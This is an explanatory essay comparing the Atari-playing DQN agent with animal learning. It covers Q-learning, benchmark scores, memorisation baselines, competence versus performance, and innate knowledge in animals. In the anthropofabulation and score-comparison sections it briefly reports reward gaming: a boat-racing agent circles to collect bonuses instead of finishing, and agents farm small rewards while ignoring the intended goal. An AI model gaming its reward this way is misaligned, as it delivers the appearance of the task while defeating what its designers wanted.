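# How deep reinforcement learning from pixels and score compares with animal learning

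## The agent that learns from pixels and score

Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, without being shown the correct actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network does the learning. The network consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths, called weights, change during training. It takes in sensory input, such as a picture, and computes what to do or how good each possible action would be. The best-known early example is DQN (deep Q-network), which researchers at DeepMind presented in *Nature* in February 2015. DQN learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, from the screen images and the score.

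DQN's developers compared several of its parts with the workings of animal brains, but the connection with animals is older than DQN. Psychologists studied learning from reward long before anyone programmed it, and DQN's algorithm began as an answer to a question about animals.

### Learning from reward in animals

Bouton's *Conditioning and Learning* treats classical and instrumental conditioning as the two most fundamental forms of learning. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event predicts another. Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a signal that regularly preceded food, and the food arrived whatever the dogs did. In instrumental conditioning (also called operant conditioning), an animal learns from the consequences of its behaviour. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever will press it more often.

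The psychologist Edward Thorndike formulated the law of effect, the classic rule of instrumental learning. *The Basic Findings In Instrumental/Operant Conditioning*, a university course text, credits him with the first truly careful observations of complex animal learning. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) wrote that when satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes "more firmly connected with the situation" and is more likely to occur when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. He defined a satisfying state by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. He thought that only observation could establish with certainty what satisfies a given animal.

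Thorndike also saw that the delay between an action and its reward affects learning. He asked readers to imagine four boxes, each with a button that releases a cat to food after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. The cat would learn to escape the one-second box fastest, and it would almost certainly never form the habit in the five-hundred-second box.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's later model of classical conditioning, published in 1972, instead has the animal predict an outcome and learn from the difference between the prediction and what happens. In this model, the animal learns nothing more from a reward it fully expects. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reinforcement Learning* entry counts the model among the earliest in reinforcement learning and notes that it captured many but not all of the known facts of classical conditioning.

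### Q-learning

Neither rule explains well how an animal learns a long chain of actions that pays off only at the end. In his lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, the computer scientist Chris Watkins gives the example of a rat heading for a cup that holds a reward. The difficulty is to explain why the rat, which has received nothing by the halfway point, doesn't learn that going halfway is worthless and stop setting out.

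Watkins took up this problem in his 1989 doctoral thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards*. Behavioural ecologists already had a mathematical method, dynamic programming, for calculating an animal's best course of behaviour. Watkins asked how the animal might learn this behaviour from experience. He treated its choices as a Markov decision process, a formal model in which a learner in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The current state has to contain everything relevant to what happens next. Andrew Barto, who was developing related methods with Richard Sutton, was on sabbatical in Cambridge that spring. Watkins recalls in *Turing Award 2025* showing an early draft to Barto, who became the external examiner.

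Q-learning, the method that came out of the thesis, is based on the action value, or Q-value. The action value Q(s, a) is the total future reward a learner can expect after taking action a in state s if it acts as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, which is 0.99 in DQN. DQN makes about fifteen decisions per second of play, so a point 100 decisions away (almost seven seconds) counts for about 0.37 of a point now, and a point a minute away counts for roughly a ten-thousandth. A learner that knew the true action values would only have to pick the action with the highest one.

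It doesn't know them, so it estimates them, and it uses its own later estimates to correct its earlier ones. After each action it computes a target:

target = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the last term is the discounted value of the best action available there. The temporal-difference error is this target minus the old estimate Q(s, a).

Suppose the old estimate for moving left is 4. The agent moves left and gains 1 point, and the best action in the new state has an estimated value of 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, and the temporal-difference error is 5.95 − 4 = 1.95. The old estimate was too low, so the learner raises it by a fraction of the error. With a fraction of 0.1, the estimate goes from 4 to 4.195.

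The same reward would have lowered the learner's value for moving left if the old estimate had been 7, because the error would have been −1.05. With an old estimate of 5.95, the value would not have changed. In this respect, Q-learning is closer to Rescorla and Wagner's theory than to Thorndike's, in which satisfaction strengthens the response it follows.

The rule also works for Watkins's rat. At first only the last step before the cup gains value, because only that step brings a reward. On later trips the step before it leads to a state that now has value, so its target rises too. Value spreads backwards along the path until even the first step has some, and the learner never has to work out where a trial begins or ends.

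### How DQN learns

In its simplest form, Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each action in each state. A table is useless for video games because almost every sequence of screens is new, and the learner would have to start from scratch on each one. DQN replaces the table with a neural network that estimates action values from images, so what it learns on one screen carries over to similar ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DQN as a bridge between Q-learning and the convolutional networks that had recently transformed image recognition, and does not credit its success to any new theory of reinforcement learning.

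DQN's state is a stack of the last four frames, which a short program first shrinks and turns grey. It needs several frames because one can't show which way a ball is moving. Three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the picture, feed a layer of 512 units. The final layer has one output for each legal action, between 4 and 18 depending on the game, and each output is the estimated value of that action. The reward is the change in the score, which the designers clipped during training so that every gain counts as 1 and every loss as −1.

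The agent learns while it plays. Every fourth frame, it picks an action and repeats it until the next decision. It usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, but sometimes picks one at random, because an agent that always followed its first estimates might never find anything better. The designers lowered the probability of a random choice steadily from 100% to 10% over the first million frames, then kept it at 10% for the rest of training.

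The training program squares the difference between the network's estimate and the target. The result is called the loss, and the aim of training is to reduce it. With the figures above, the loss is 1.95², or about 3.8. The program calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The 2015 version also limited the error used in each update to between −1 and 1, so an error of 1.95 would have had the same effect on the weights as an error of 1. When the game ends, there is no next state, so the target is just the last reward.

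Neural networks had given trouble with this method before, partly because the same weights produce the values for every screen. Adjusting them to raise the value of moving left from 4 toward its target of 5.95 will probably also raise the values for the next screen, which is very similar. If the best value there rises from 5 to 5.2, the target rises to about 6.15, so correcting the estimate also moves its target. The values can then oscillate or grow without limit. DQN therefore computes the targets with a second network, the target network, which is a copy of the first. This copy is refreshed only at intervals, so the targets stay fixed between refreshes.

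The other safeguard is experience replay. DQN stores each transition (the state, action, reward and next state) in a memory that holds the most recent million, and it trains on random batches of 32 from this memory. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave several reasons for this in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which reported on an earlier version that played seven games. The network can learn from each transition many times. Random draws also break up runs of nearly identical frames, which make poor training material. And they weaken a feedback loop. If the network currently favours moving left, new experience comes mostly from the left side of the screen, and a network trained only on that could get stuck there.

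DQN is model-free, meaning that it learns what actions are worth without building a model of the game that it could use to plan ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) showed that DQN can overestimate these values because its learning target uses the highest estimate among the next actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 5 and the network estimates them at 4 and 6. The estimates are right on average, but the target uses the 6. The paper compared DQN's predictions on six games with the discounted rewards that its best policy then collected. The predictions were consistently too high, in some games vastly so. The remedy was to let the current network choose the best next action and the frozen copy estimate its value. Scores on several games rose considerably, so the overestimates had also been hurting DQN's play.

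### The scores of 2015

The designers trained a separate network on each of the 49 games, but used the same network layout, learning algorithm and settings for all of them. They had chosen the settings through informal trials on five of the games. For comparison, a professional games tester played each game on the same emulator, with the sound off, after about two hours of practice.

Raw points mean different things in different games, so the team used what is now called the human-normalised score. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post by two of the agent's authors, give the formula:

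100 × (DQN's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On a scale where random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 of the 49 games. It beat the tester on 23 games and earlier machine learning methods on 43. The scores below come from *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a follow-up that lists DQN's results for every game.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | DQN | Human-normalised score |
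|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,297.6 | 42,684.1 | 2,539% |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 4.3 | 71.8 | 1,707% |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 31.8 | 401.2 | 1,327% |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,652.3 | 1,975.5 | 121% |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 20,181.8 | 5,286.0 | 26% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 15,693.4 | 2,311.0 | 13% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 1,787.6 | 3% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0 | 4,366.7 | 0.0 | 0% |

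The very high percentages depend as much on the tester's scores as on DQN's. In Video Pinball, the tester did only about 6% better than random play, so the formula divides by a small number and gives a very large result. "Human level" in this literature means the level of that one person, because the standard human baseline for Atari research is, as *CALE* (2024) points out, a single expert's average score.

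DQN's performance also depended on where the game started. In the original test, each game began normally, apart from a short random wait. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports a test in which DQN took over from 100 positions in a human professional's play, with a longer time limit. DQN reached 75% of the human score on 19 games in this test, compared with 29 in the original. In Alien, its average fell from 3,069 points to 570, while the human average barely changed. A drop of that size suggests that part of DQN's skill was tied to the situations its own play usually led to, although some of the new starting positions may have been harder.

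Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, shows the method at its best. After several hundred games, DQN was digging a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball bounced around behind it, clearing bricks with no further help. Kumaran and Hassabis called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". The network's estimates of future reward partly fit that description. They rose from about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks to about 21 just before the ball broke through, before the agent had scored the resulting points. But Q-learning produces such a rise whenever a situation has regularly led to reward. The agent doesn't need to have imagined the tunnel beforehand, and DQN has no mechanism for doing so.

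Rewards are rare in Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores a dangerous underground maze. In games of this kind, a player may need hundreds of actions before scoring at all (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020, *Agent57*). DQN explores by pressing buttons at random, which hardly ever produces the right sequence. Until it does, every reward is zero and the temporal-difference error carries no information about which actions lead towards a point.

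Later agents performed far better than DQN. Agent57, which adds a self-generated reward for novelty and adjusts how much it explores, was the first to beat the human benchmark on every game in a slightly larger set of 57. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) then introduced an agent that needed less experience. It averaged about 41,000 points in Alien after 200 million frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57 after a billion.

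### The likenesses the authors claimed

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues wrote that their network learned from the video, the rewards, the signal that a game had ended and the set of possible actions, "just as a human player would". This is roughly fair as a description of the information available to the learner, but it leaves out what a person knows before playing. Kumaran and Hassabis acknowledged two years later that someone playing Breakout for the first time already knows how a ball bounces off a wall.

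The 2015 paper made more specific comparisons, with the brain. One concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger. The paper cited parallels between short bursts of activity in dopamine-releasing neurons and the temporal-difference error as evidence that animals also use a form of reinforcement learning. These parallels apply to temporal-difference algorithms in general, not specifically to DQN, and the paper included no neural recordings of its own.

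They also likened the network's layers to the visual system. In convolutional networks, early units respond to small patches of the image and later ones combine the results. This basic design comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex in cats. The likeness here is in the layout, which engineers had built into such networks decades before DQN.

Kumaran and Hassabis made a bolder claim about experience replay. They called it "neurobiologically inspired" and wrote that the hippocampus, a brain structure central to memory, physically carries out such a process when it rapidly reactivates recent experiences during rest. Kumaran also told R&D World that parts of the Atari system drew on complementary learning systems theory, which holds that the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and replays them to the slower-learning cortex. DQN performed far worse when the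 team switched replay off, which shows that it depends on replay. But an experiment with Atari games can't show whether animals use replay to update values in the same way.

In DQN the error signal reaches every layer, including those that process the image, so the score helps determine which visual features the network learns to detect. "Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" links this to evidence from primates that reward during perceptual training can change how the visual cortex represents what the animal sees. The similarity is in the outcome of learning, and it could hold even if brains and networks adjust their connections by entirely different means.

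## What it means for two learners to resemble each other

DQN's developers compared its learning signal to dopamine, the layout of its network to the visual cortex, and its scores to those of the games tester. Learners that are alike in one of these ways can be quite different in the others. The table lists six respects in which learners can be compared, using a rat that learns to find food in a maze as the animal.

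| Respect | Question | DQN | Rat in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem faced | What does the learner have to achieve, and with what information? | Raise the score, given the screen | Reach food, given its senses |
| Behaviour reached | What does it end up doing? | Plays the game | Runs to the food |
| Learning rule | How does experience change it? | Reduces the temporal-difference error | Only partly known |
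| Physical mechanism | What carries out the rule? | A program on computer chips | Neurons and chemical messengers |
| Representations | What internal activity stands for the current situation? | Activity in the network's layers | Activity in the brain |
| Course of development | What does it start with, and how does it become skilled? | Random weights, then practice at one game | An evolved brain and body, then growth and varied experience |

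### Marr's three levels

*Computational Foundations of Natural Intelligence* describes a coarser division, the three levels of analysis that David Marr proposed with Poggio. The computational level specifies what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level how it solves the problem, and the implementational level how its physical parts carry out the solution. An abacus and a pocket calculator both add, so they are alike at the computational level, but they follow different procedures and are made of different materials.

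In the table, the problem belongs to the computational level, the learning rule and representations to the algorithmic level, and the physical mechanism to the implementational level. The three levels together explain behaviour. Development falls outside the scheme, which describes how a system works but not how it came to work that way.

Reinforcement learning seems to fit these levels unusually well, and *Reinforcement learning with Marr* (2016) says many people regard it as their "poster child". The goal of maximising reward readily leads to algorithms whose quantities strikingly resemble signals in the brain. But the article describes open questions at every level. The close fit also makes it easy to mistake evidence about one level for evidence about another.

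### From equal scores to equal abilities

Someone who reads the 2015 results might reason like this:

1. DQN gets only what a player gets, the screen and the score.
2. It reaches scores comparable to a person's.
3. Animals, including people, learn from reward.
4. So DQN learns as animals do.
5. So it has acquired similar representations and abilities.

In 2015, Mnih and colleagues made claims close to all three premises, including that DQN was "privy only to the inputs a human player would have". They did not state the two conclusions this broadly.

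DQN and the human tester received nearly the same inputs. The games ran at the same speed for both, but DQN got some extra help. In games with a life counter, the emulator sent it the number of lives left, and the training program treated each lost life as the end of a game. DQN also received each change in the score as a separate signal, whereas a person has to recognise which digits on the screen are the score. Even identical inputs would not make the learners alike, because they may process the same picture differently.

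Two learners can earn similar scores and still behave differently. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*, define reinforcement learning as the problem of improving one's actions using rewards alone, and note that researchers have devised a wide variety of algorithms and architectures for solving it. DQN and a rat can therefore both be reinforcement learners and share nothing else, so the fact that animals learn from reward doesn't show that DQN learns as they do. How animals learn is also uncertain. Gershman and Ölveczky (2020) observe in *The neurobiology of deep reinforcement learning*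 that Thorndike, Pavlov and others found their rules in simple experiments, and that explaining how animals solve complex problems is a further step.

Even a shared learning rule would not guarantee shared representations, because what a network learns to detect also depends on its experience. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes how people shown a cat with the skin texture of an elephant answer "cat", while many convolutional networks answer "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues got networks to rely on shape instead by training them on pictures whose texture no longer indicated the category.

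### A memorised sequence of key presses

Neither the original Atari console nor the standard research emulator had a source of randomness, so the same key presses from the start always produced the same game. A player could score well by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen.

Machado and colleagues tested a method called the Brute, which exploits this. It stores the games it has played as a tree, in which each different key press starts a new branch, and records the rewards. It calculates the value of each press by working backwards from the ends of the branches. Then it follows the best path it has found, with an occasional random press in case there is a better one. The Brute identifies a situation by the entire history that led to it, so if two different sequences lead to nearly identical screens, nothing it has learned about one helps with the other.

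The team trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames, a quarter of what DQN had in 2015, and averaged their scores over the last 100 games. They then repeated the training with "sticky actions", where the emulator has a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the new key press and repeating the previous one.

| Game | Brute, normal game | DQN, normal game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
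|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 3,501 | 308 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 4,687 | 428 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 32.2 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 1,397 | 81 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 673 | 148 | 687 |

In the normal versions of Asterix and Space Invaders, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN. Its 1,432 points in Space Invaders would be about 85% on the human-normalised scale of 2015, above the 75% that counted as human level, although the two tests differed in their details. In an earlier study that used another test procedure, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

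For Space Invaders, all three premises hold as well for the Brute as for DQN. The Brute gets no more information than a player, its score is comparable to a person's, and it learns from reward. Like Q-learning, it passes value backwards from later rewards to earlier actions. But it has no representation it could apply to a screen reached in a new way. The premises can all be true and the conclusion false, so the argument is invalid, even if its conclusion is true of DQN.

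With sticky actions, the Brute's score in Space Invaders fell to 148, the same as random play in the 2015 tests, while DQN's scores hardly changed. When key presses can misfire, a good player has to respond to what is on the screen, and DQN evidently does. However, *Dopamine* (2018), which presents a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a later agent.

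The random wait at the start of each game in the 2015 test would not have been enough to detect a learner that had only memorised a sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well after such a wait, because everything that follows is predictable. But DQN also chose its moves at random 5% of the time during testing, and a memorised sequence would probably have failed before long under those conditions.

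Suppose that a monkey with a joystick also averaged 1,400 points in Space Invaders. It might have memorised a routine, learned which screens predict reward, as DQN does, or grasped that shots travel in straight lines and that bunkers block them. The score alone would not distinguish these possibilities. If the joystick sometimes stuck, a memorised routine would fail, but an animal that watches the screen should still be able to play well. *First return, then explore* (2020) similarly assumes that human-level scores should still be possible with sticky actions, because the games were designed for people. An experimenter would have to change the game itself to find out whether the monkey understood how shots and bunkers work.

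### Performance and competence

A low score can be as misleading as a high one. Firestone, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, explains why using the distinction between competence and performance that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is the knowledge underlying what a system can do. Performance is how the system behaves when it uses that knowledge. Limits on memory, attention or movement can impair performance even when the knowledge is intact. A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim".

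Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that infants do know about gravity and that something else, perhaps poor control of their hands, keeps them from showing it. In other cases, the difference remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

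The same care applies to machines. Some image-recognition networks confidently label abstract patterns as, for example, a crossword puzzle. This is less strange given that the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed the results with a different statistical approach and still found agreement above chance. Other failures remain after such checks. Nine convolutional networks learned to judge whether two shapes touched, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether the shapes were the same. Firestone finds no performance limit that would explain this and considers it a deep difference between the networks and people.

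DQN scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge because its random exploration was weak. The score doesn't show that its network was incapable of representing a good way to play. Some of DQN's successes may also reflect less knowledge than they seem to. DQN has no nerves or muscles to delay its key presses, which may explain part of its lead over the human tester in fast games such as Boxing.

The distinction is easy to abuse, because someone defending a learner can always blame its failure on some obstacle. A claim of hidden competence needs a test that removes the obstacle, as the floating objects did for infants. Buckner (2021) adds, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, that researchers can define the same competence in different ways and can then mistake a disagreement about what matters for one about the facts.

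### Anthropofabulation

Buckner, a philosopher at the University of Houston, thinks researchers examine the human side of these comparisons too little. He uses "anthropofabulation" for the bias of both defining an ability by its human form and exaggerating how well humans perform. In some studies, for instance, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced strangers through Plexiglas. Someone who assumes that human performance doesn't depend on such support will overlook this difference and attribute the chimpanzees' poorer performance to their minds.

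Buckner finds the same bias in criticisms of deep reinforcement learning. In a boat-racing game, an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect bonus items instead of finishing the race. Critics see such cases as evidence that these agents don't understand their tasks. Buckner replies that people exploit badly designed rewards too, and nobody concludes that they misunderstood the game. One trick in *Fallout 4* was to spend twelve hours building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues, because each brought a small gain in experience points.

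This is a good reply to anyone who treats the boat's behaviour as proof of an alien kind of learning. But it doesn't show that the agent and the players went wrong for the same reason, because making the same mistake is no better evidence of a shared process than getting the same score. Buckner aims only to rebut particular criticisms, and leaves open whether such networks can reason about causes or transfer their strategies to radically different tasks.

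### Adults, newborns and other animals

Adult players are the natural standard for scores because the games were made for them. But as Botvinick and colleagues point out, adults bring a lifetime of experience to every new task. The tester's scores after two hours of practice are therefore weak evidence of how fast a person without that experience would learn.

Newborns have far less experience than adults, which makes them more useful for studying what a learner starts with. But they can't play Atari games, and psychologists have to infer what they know from indirect signs such as how long they look at something. Researchers who used a standard based on adults would misjudge them. Firestone remarks that a small child would almost certainly do badly on the behavioural part of Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates how brain-like a model is, despite having a human brain.

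Researchers can control upbringing and rewards much more closely in other animals than in humans, and can often record from single neurons. Much of the evidence about reward signals in the brain comes from such work. But species differ in their senses and in what they want. Firestone notes that experimenters reward rodents with water or cocaine, children with stickers and adults with money.

In the argument from equal scores, the human-level scores come from a professional adult game tester, and the evidence about learning from reward comes largely from laboratory animals. Adding that DQN started from random weights invites a comparison with newborns as well. Evidence about one of these learners doesn't automatically apply to another. For example, recordings from a monkey's dopamine neurons can't explain how the tester scored in Montezuma's Revenge, and the tester's score doesn't show what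 an infant knows about falling objects.

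## Raw pixels and what an animal has at birth

DQN started learning each game with random weights, but its designers had already prepared the pixels, which descriptions of it often call raw, and chosen a network layout that suits pictures. Newborn animals also start with a good deal in place, although researchers disagree about how much of it is knowledge and where it comes from.

### From the screen to the network

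An Atari frame is 210 pixels high and 160 wide, in colour, and the emulator produces 60 frames per second. Before DQN receives any of these frames, a program compares each one with the frame before it and keeps the brighter value at every pixel. Atari games could draw an object in only every other frame, because 1970s television screens faded slowly enough to hide the gaps. Without the comparison, an enemy could be missing from the picture when the agent has to act. The program then converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the previous three. The network receives 28,224 numbers, about a fourteenth as many as four full-size colour frames contain.

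Machado and colleagues explain that these steps make the games easier to learn, as does repeating each action for four frames. But they also limit DQN, which receives a picture only every fourth frame. Its stack therefore covers about a quarter of a second, and it has no other memory of the game in progress.

The lives counter can also help an agent learn to avoid dying if training ends the game at each lost life, as it did for DQN. Machado and colleagues advise against using the counter, partly because it is game-specific information and partly because other researchers had found that using it can make agents play worse. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) compared a later agent's scores with and without a similar use of life information and concluded that researchers shouldn't compare results obtained with it to results obtained without it.

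DQN's preprocessing is not essential for learning Atari games. In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) gave a different agent single colour frames at full resolution and a network that could carry information forward from earlier frames. Across 57 games, it did better than a version with the standard preprocessing. The two versions also had different networks, so the memory may explain the gain. An agent that learned how long to repeat each action did almost as well as one that always repeated it four times. On 28 simulated movement tasks, without any retuning, the agent with learned components did much better on average than the one with the usual Atari settings, so some of those settings are evidently better suited to Atari than to learning in general.

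Even the unprocessed frames are cleaner than what an eye or a camera provides. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a setup in which a learner sees the game screen through a camera and plays through a robot that moves a real Atari joystick. The emulator, by contrast, gives DQN perfectly aligned pixels, carries out its key presses exactly and pauses while the program computes.

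### What convolution builds in

Studying cats in the late 1950s and the 1960s, Hubel and Wiesel found simple cells, which respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field. Complex cells respond to the same angle across a somewhat larger area, and they proposed that each complex cell combines the signals of several simple cells. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network on this plan in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postal codes.

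DQN's first layer has 32 filters. Each filter has 256 weights, which cover a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames, and the network applies the same weights at 400 positions across the picture. The layer therefore has 8,192 weights, plus a few constants. If each of its 12,800 units had a separate weight for every input number, the layer would need about 361 million weights.

This layout builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one part of the screen is worth detecting everywhere. DQN would otherwise have to learn both from play. If DQN learns to detect a ball in the top left corner, the same filter already detects it in the bottom right.

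Brains can't do this in the same way, because each neuron in the cortex has its own synapses (the connections between neurons), and nothing copies their strengths to neurons that serve other parts of the visual field. Similar detectors at different places have to develop separately. So this useful part of DQN's structure resembles the cortex more in its results than in how it works.

### An animal's eyes and body

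A person playing Breakout sees fine detail only near the centre of their gaze, which moves several times a second, so they have to choose where to look. DQN receives the whole screen at once. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, describe the networks that researchers usually compare with animals as "disembodied passive consumers of data". DQN is not entirely passive, because its key presses affect what it receives next, but it can't turn its head or walk around an object to see the other side.

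Waves of spontaneous activity also cross the retina before the eyes open. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) describe these waves as bounded patches that move along continuous paths, somewhat like objects. An animal may therefore get some practice with object-like patterns before birth or hatching.

### Zador's argument

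Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks that artificial intelligence researchers greatly overestimate how much animals learn. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring that evolution encoded in the genome. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders are ready to hunt from birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

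His evolutionary argument compares two imaginary species that become equally capable as adults. Members of one have 98% of their adult ability at birth, while members of the other have 50% and need a month to learn the rest. If nothing else differs, the first species will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive the month and they can breed sooner. Learning is useful when the environment changes too fast for evolution to follow, or when the details are local. For example, an animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the fruit grows.

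Zador also points out that one network that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second for months to get as many. This is a good argument that children don't learn mainly from labelled examples, but it doesn't apply to DQN, which learns without labels.

The genome sets a limit on what an animal can inherit. Zador's calculation for humans goes like this:

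- The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each can be one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte.
- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses.
- Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

A full list of the human brain's connections would be some 600,000 times too long for the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so a list of its connections would fit in its genome, and its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next. The human genome can only contain rules for wiring the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggests that it may be an advantage, because a short set of rules has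 to capture what is generally useful and leave out the rest.

The calculation shows that a human brain can't inherit its wiring connection by connection, but not how much behaviour is innate. Someone could even use it to argue for learning, since whatever the genome can't specify has to come from somewhere else. Zador answers that short rules can produce very large circuits. For example, a grid of any size needs only the rule that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. This example leaves open whether short rules can also produce a circuit that does something difficult, such as hunting.

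Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one, computing the strength of the connection between any two units from the units' labels. The large network, a later relative of DQN with 3.3 million weights, played the Atari game Beam Rider. When its weights came from a genomic network 492 times smaller, it played its first game almost as well as a fully trained network. Its first games were still very good at about 3,500-fold compression. Results were similar for Space Invaders.

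So a short description can hold enough to play an Atari game. But the head start did not make later learning faster. On a set of photographs in ten categories, a network generated from a genome 92 times smaller began at 76% correct, where chance is 10%. It then improved along the same curve as an ordinary network that had reached 76% by training. The information in the genome also didn't always help with new tasks. A network that started with compressed knowledge of handwritten digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. In another test, however, transferring only the first two layers of the photograph network did help with learning to read house numbers.

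### Evolution as earlier training

Zador proposes that the long training of an artificial network corresponds to evolution and learning combined. Evolution is a slow outer loop, in which the number of offspring acts as the reward, and each animal's learning is a fast inner loop. He half-seriously suggests renaming supervised learning "supervised evolution". On this view, comparing an animal with a network that starts from random weights is unfair if the comparison counts only the animal's experience since birth.

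Comparing evolution to training helps explain where an animal's head start comes from, because both can fit a system to regularities in its surroundings. But DQN's training program calculates a separate correction for every weight thousands of times an hour, while evolution gets one result per lifetime and changes wiring rules, not individual synapses. A parent's learned skills also don't pass into its genes. Shuvaev and colleagues broke this rule for convenience by repeatedly feeding trained weights back into the genome. They call this biologically unrealistic, although they think its net effect resembles that of natural selection.

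DQN practised each game it was tested on, such as Breakout, whereas the human games tester inherited eyes and a brain that evolution had shaped for other purposes. The research that produced DQN is a closer counterpart to evolution than its training is. Engineers had spent decades working out which network layouts suit images, and DQN's designers chose its settings by trying them on five of the games. If evolution counts as part of an animal's training, this work should count as part of DQN's.

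Humans fit Zador's picture less well than spiders do, and he calls them an outlier because they spend so long learning. In *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024) propose that babies spend their helpless months finding patterns in what they see and hear, as large artificial networks do before they train on particular tasks. Much of this earlier training would therefore happen after birth. Infants' senses deliver rich information long before they can walk or talk. The researchers also dispute the common explanation that babies are helpless because their brains are still immature, citing a model of the timing of 271 events in brain development across 18 mammal species, in which human birth comes relatively late in the sequence. Their proposal is still a hypothesis, and they acknowledge the difficulty that macaques seem to develop quite similar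 visual representations despite a shorter period of helplessness.

### Chicks in a world where hidden objects jump

Inherited knowledge is hard to separate from early learning in babies, because nobody can control everything a baby sees. Researchers can separate the two in newly hatched chicks. Chicks can walk almost at once, and they imprint, which means they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it.

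Wood and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two opposite walls. The only object each chick saw was virtual. For the first four days, this object repeatedly moved behind one of two virtual barriers, which then sank into the floor. Four chicks lived in a natural world, where the object always reappeared behind the barrier it had moved behind. Four lived in an unnatural world, where it always reappeared behind the other barrier. Both worlds were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of these events.

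In the tests that followed, the barriers stayed up and the researchers measured where the chick spent the next two minutes. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the barrier where the object had disappeared. If they had learned only from what they saw, those from the unnatural world should have gone to the opposite barrier. The researchers conclude that chicks have object permanence, the expectation that hidden objects continue to exist and move along continuous paths, and that contrary evidence doesn't remove it.

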